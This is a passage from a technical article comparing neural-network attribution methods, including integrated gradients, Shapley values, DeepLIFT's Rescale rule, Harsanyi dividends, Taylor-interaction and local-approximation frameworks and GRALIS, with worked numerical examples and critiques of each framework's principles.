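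Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG is the only attribution method that follows this rule for single terms and satisfies a continuity condition. The condition applies to analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. As a Taylor approximation to such a function improves, its attributions must approach those of the function.

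### Why the Rescale rule has no share

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule doesn't appear in the table because its split depends on how the network computes a term. One network could compute x₁x₂² with a single layer of neurons that cube their inputs:

x₁x₂² = [(x₁ + x₂)³ + (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₁³] / 6

Another could first compute u = x₂² and then multiply it by x₁ with a second layer of squares:

x₁u = [(x₁ + u)² − x₁² − u²] / 2

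From a zero baseline, the Rescale multiplier is z² for a neuron that cubes its pre-activation z, and z for one that squares it. In the network of cubes, x₁ gets

x₁ × [(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² − 2x₁²] / 6 = x₁x₂² / 3

which matches IG, as it must with one hidden layer. In the network of squares, x₁ gets

x₁ × [(x₁ + u) − x₁] / 2 = x₁x₂² / 2

which matches the Shapley value. Both networks compute the same function, so no formula based only on the exponents can describe the Rescale rule.

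### Harsanyi dividends

The Shapley value's equal split doesn't require a polynomial. It needs only the size of each interaction, which the Harsanyi dividend measures. With v(S) again the output after the features in S have switched, the dividend of a set S is

H(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For a single feature, this is the change in output when that feature alone switches. For a pair, it is

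v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

which is the part of the pair's joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. For groups of features, the dividends are the interaction pots of Belahcen and Mussard. The dividends of all nonempty sets add up to f(x) − f(x').

For the two-neuron network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the dividends are 0 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 for the pair. If the methods all assign x₂ its own effect of 1, they differ only in how they divide the remaining 1 between x₁ and x₂.

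| Method | Attributions | x₁'s share of the interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 3/2) | 1/2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 4/3) | 2/3 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 1 |

IG gives the whole interaction to x₁ because of how the interaction develops along the line from the baseline to the input. Once both neurons are on, the output minus the effect of x₂ alone equals h, the first neuron's activation, which depends only on x₁.

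Baniecki and colleagues point out that some methods for measuring interactions mix them with individual effects. Integrated Hessians, for example, applies IG to IG's own attributions. In x₁ + x₁x₂², IG gives x₂ two thirds of I, and the second application assigns two thirds of that, or 4I/9, to x₂ as an individual effect. But x₂ has no effect by itself, since the interaction is zero whenever x₁ is zero.

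Their meta-attributions avoid this by keeping one feature at its input value and measuring how its attribution changes as the others switch from baseline to input values. When x₂ is at its baseline, IG gives x₁ an attribution of x₁. When x₂ is at its input value, that attribution becomes x₁ + I/3, so the influence of x₂ on the attribution of x₁ is I/3. The influence of x₁ on the attribution of x₂ is 2I/3.

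### Fourteen methods as ways of sharing effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, apply this kind of analysis to many more methods. They replace the network with its Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of products of powers of the changes δᵢ. The terms that contain only one feature make up that feature's independent effect, and the terms that contain exactly the features in a set S make up the interaction effect of S.

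They prove that this interaction effect equals the Harsanyi dividend. When a feature is at its baseline, its change is zero, so every term that contains it is zero. Therefore, for every set of features T, the effects of the sets within T add up to v(T) − v(∅), and only the dividends have this property.

One of their examples is a model that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0):

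f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

The book adds 3 to the output on its own, and the interaction adds 2 when the book, desk and lamp are all present. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3. Occlusion gives the book 5, because removing it removes both effects, and gives the desk and the lamp 2 each. The occlusion attributions add up to 9, but the output is 5.

Deng and colleagues write every attribution as a weighted sum of independent effects and interaction effects, and the methods differ in the weights. For backward-pass methods other than epsilon-LRP, the weights describe only one layer at a time. The researchers then propose three principles for a fair split:

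- Low approximation error: the attributions should cover almost all of the Taylor series.
- No unrelated allocation: an effect should go only to the features that produce it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

The table shows the weights and verdicts for most of the methods.

| Method | What a feature receives | Principle violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
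| Gradient times input; epsilon-LRP with ReLUs | A first-order term only | Low approximation error |
| Occlusion of one feature | Its own effect and the whole of each interaction it takes part in | Complete allocation |
| Integrated gradients; Rescale rule | Its own effect and kᵢ/K of each interaction term | None |
| Shapley values; Deep SHAP | Its own effect and an equal share of each interaction | None |
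| RevealCancel rule | Like Rescale within a group of the same sign; each group gets half of a term that involves both | None |
| Deep Taylor; LRP-αβ | Also part of interactions among features of the opposite sign | No unrelated allocation |

Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ are backward-pass methods related to epsilon-LRP that treat positive contributions differently from negative ones. Deep Taylor assigns all attribution to the inputs with positive contributions, even for effects that come only from the inputs with negative contributions.

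### Do the principles beg the question?

If a method covers the whole Taylor series and allocates every effect completely, its attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x'). These principles therefore include completeness, which IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value satisfy by design. Srinivas and Fleuret assign part of the output to biases, so they would have no reason to accept these principles.

The principles also don't help a user choose between IG and the Shapley value. A method that assigned each interaction entirely to its alphabetically first feature would satisfy all three. Deng and colleagues say that a method can follow the principles without being ideal.

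Some of the researchers' judgments depend on the point around which they expand the Taylor series. They fault gradient times input for ignoring higher-order terms, but they expand the function around the input for this method and around the baseline for the others. If they expanded it around a zero baseline here too, gradient times input would count each term as many times as its degree. In x₁ + x₁x₂², it would count the interaction x₁x₂² three times, which violates complete allocation, a principle they say the method satisfies.

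The framework's classification of occlusion changed between versions for the same reason. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues expanded the function around the input and classed occlusion as leaving out interactions. In 2023, they expanded it around the baseline and found that occlusion counts interactions repeatedly. Both descriptions are correct. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives each feature 1. The expansion around the baseline has one term, an interaction worth 1, which occlusion counts twice. In the expansion around the input, removing both features changes the output by −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, where the final +1 is the interaction that occlusion leaves out.

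The principles changed too. One 2021 principle required an unbiased baseline, because a black baseline favors bright pixels over dark ones. IG and the Rescale rule failed it, but the Shapley value passed, although it also sets absent features to a baseline value. Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using gradients from a late layer, satisfied every principle in 2021 but violated the principle of low approximation error in 2023.

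The favourable conclusion about the Rescale rule doesn't extend to whole networks. An earlier section described two networks that always give the same output. At (3, 1), the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that always outputs 0. Its Rescale attributions at (3, 1) are (−0.5, 0.5), even though neither feature affects its output.

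In 2021 Deng and colleagues considered both ways of sharing interactions reasonable. They recommended IG when the features are investments, because whoever pays more deserves a larger return, and the Shapley value for neighbouring pixels. In their example,

g = x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃²

at (10, 2, 1), IG gives x₁ 1,593 and x₂ 567, while the Shapley value gives each of them 1,087. But IG divides each term according to its exponents, whatever the size of the investments. The term x₁x₂² is worth 40, and IG gives two thirds of it to the investor who paid 2 and only one third to the investor who paid 10.

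In the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues also tested the formulas by using the first- and second-order terms to predict the actual attributions of seven methods. The error was at most 0.16 per cent on second-order polynomials and 2.69 per cent on a small sigmoid network trained on MNIST. However, the baseline was the input with random noise added. A short Taylor series fits better when the baseline is closer to the input, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be with a distant baseline such as a black image. They didn't test the backward-pass methods or any ReLU networks.

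They also found that methods satisfying all three principles usually had lower infidelity on MNIST, meaning they predicted the effects of perturbations better. On ImageNet, these methods were slightly better on average at locating the labelled object.

### Attribution as fitting a simple model

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) unifies eight methods without using interactions, by showing that each approximates the network with a simpler function near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the set of altered inputs on which the approximation should hold) and their loss (the measure of how badly it fits). Of the four methods compared here, the framework covers gradient times input, IG and, through an estimator called KernelSHAP, the Shapley value, but not DeepLIFT. The modified-gradient framework of Ancona and colleagues covers DeepLIFT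 but not the Shapley value.

The fits are simple for the two-neuron network at (2, 2):

- For gradient times input, the linear function has to match the slopes at the input, which are both 1. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives (2, 2).
- For IG, its slopes have to be as close as possible, in average squared distance, to the gradient along the line. The gradient is 0 on half of the line and 1 on the other half, so the best slopes are 1/2 and the attributions are (1, 1).
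- For the Shapley value, the attributions have to sum to 2 and come as close as possible to the outputs with one feature switched, 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The best fit misses both by the same amount, which gives (1/2, 3/2).

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no method is best in every neighbourhood. In the same network, for example, lowering x₁ by 0.1 from its input value lowers the output by 0.1. The slopes for gradient times input predict this exactly, while IG predicts a fall of 0.05 and the Shapley value predicts 0.025. On the mixed inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), the Shapley values have the lowest total squared error, at 0.5, compared with 1 for IG and 5 for gradient times input.

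One proposal is to choose the method that most faithfully approximates the model. This is more useful to users than the Taylor principles because they can test it by altering inputs in the way that matters for their task and checking which method best predicts the model's outputs. However, they still have to decide which alterations matter.

### GRALIS

Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, takes a more abstract approach to the same problem. The paper uses the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions on spaces of functions. It shows that any attribution that depends linearly and continuously on f has a unique form as an integral of

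weight × contribution of the feature in one context

IG uses points on the line from the baseline to the input as contexts, while the Shapley value uses the sets of features that have already switched to their input values. The result also applies to LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs.

The form can differ between features and between methods, so it doesn't by itself predict when two methods agree. Fanale acknowledges that earlier frameworks had already unified overlapping groups of methods. The Rescale rule's attributions depend on more than f, as the two networks for x₁x₂² show, so the theorem doesn't cover the rule unless the network's design is fixed.

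The more practical addition is a new estimator that combines the Shapley value's random sets with gradients along a path. The bound on its numerical error shrinks as 1/√m with m random samples and as 1/k² with k points on each path. But the estimator doesn't satisfy completeness when features interact. For a multilinear function with Shapley weights, an interaction among d features receives 1/d of its true value. Its attributions for x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore add up to 1/2, while those from IG and the Shapley value add up to 1. Fanale gives an exact formula for the shortfall. The experiments so far are preliminary and use 1,187 images of breast tissue.

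### ReLU networks and distant baselines

The shares based on exponents assume that the Taylor series adds up to the network's output. In a ReLU network, the series doesn't account for kinks between the baseline and the input. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is flat around a baseline of 0, so every Taylor term is zero, but the output rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 2.

Deng and colleagues suggest studying networks with the smooth softplus function instead. A sharper version, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its Taylor series converges over a smaller range. If it replaces the ReLU in this example with β = 10, the series around the baseline converges only for x within about 1.05 of zero, so adding more terms can't make it converge at the input, x = 2.

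The attributions are more robust than the Taylor series. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG attributions for softplus approximations of a ReLU network converge to those for the network itself as the approximations improve. Harsanyi dividends don't depend on derivatives, so they describe the Shapley value exactly on any network. But finding how IG divides an interaction in a ReLU network requires following the interaction along the line from the baseline to the input, as with the two-neuron network.

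Computing every dividend or Taylor term is also impractical for most models, because every set of features has a dividend and a Taylor series can have infinitely many terms. Pairwise interactions take less computation, but they miss effects that depend on three or more features together.

### What a common formula leaves open

Writing two methods in the same form shows where they differ, but not which one is right. Sarpong and Commey argue that this question usually has no answer until the user chooses which properties an attribution should have. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

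The 2025 paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes a stronger objection, which applies even when the methods agree. It argues that users learn nothing about a model's decision function from a single explanation unless they also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. For example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG and the Shapley value both give (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂ and for (x₁ + x₂)/2. Users can't tell from these attributions whether resetting x₁ to zero would reduce the output to 0, as in the product, or to 1/2, as in the average.
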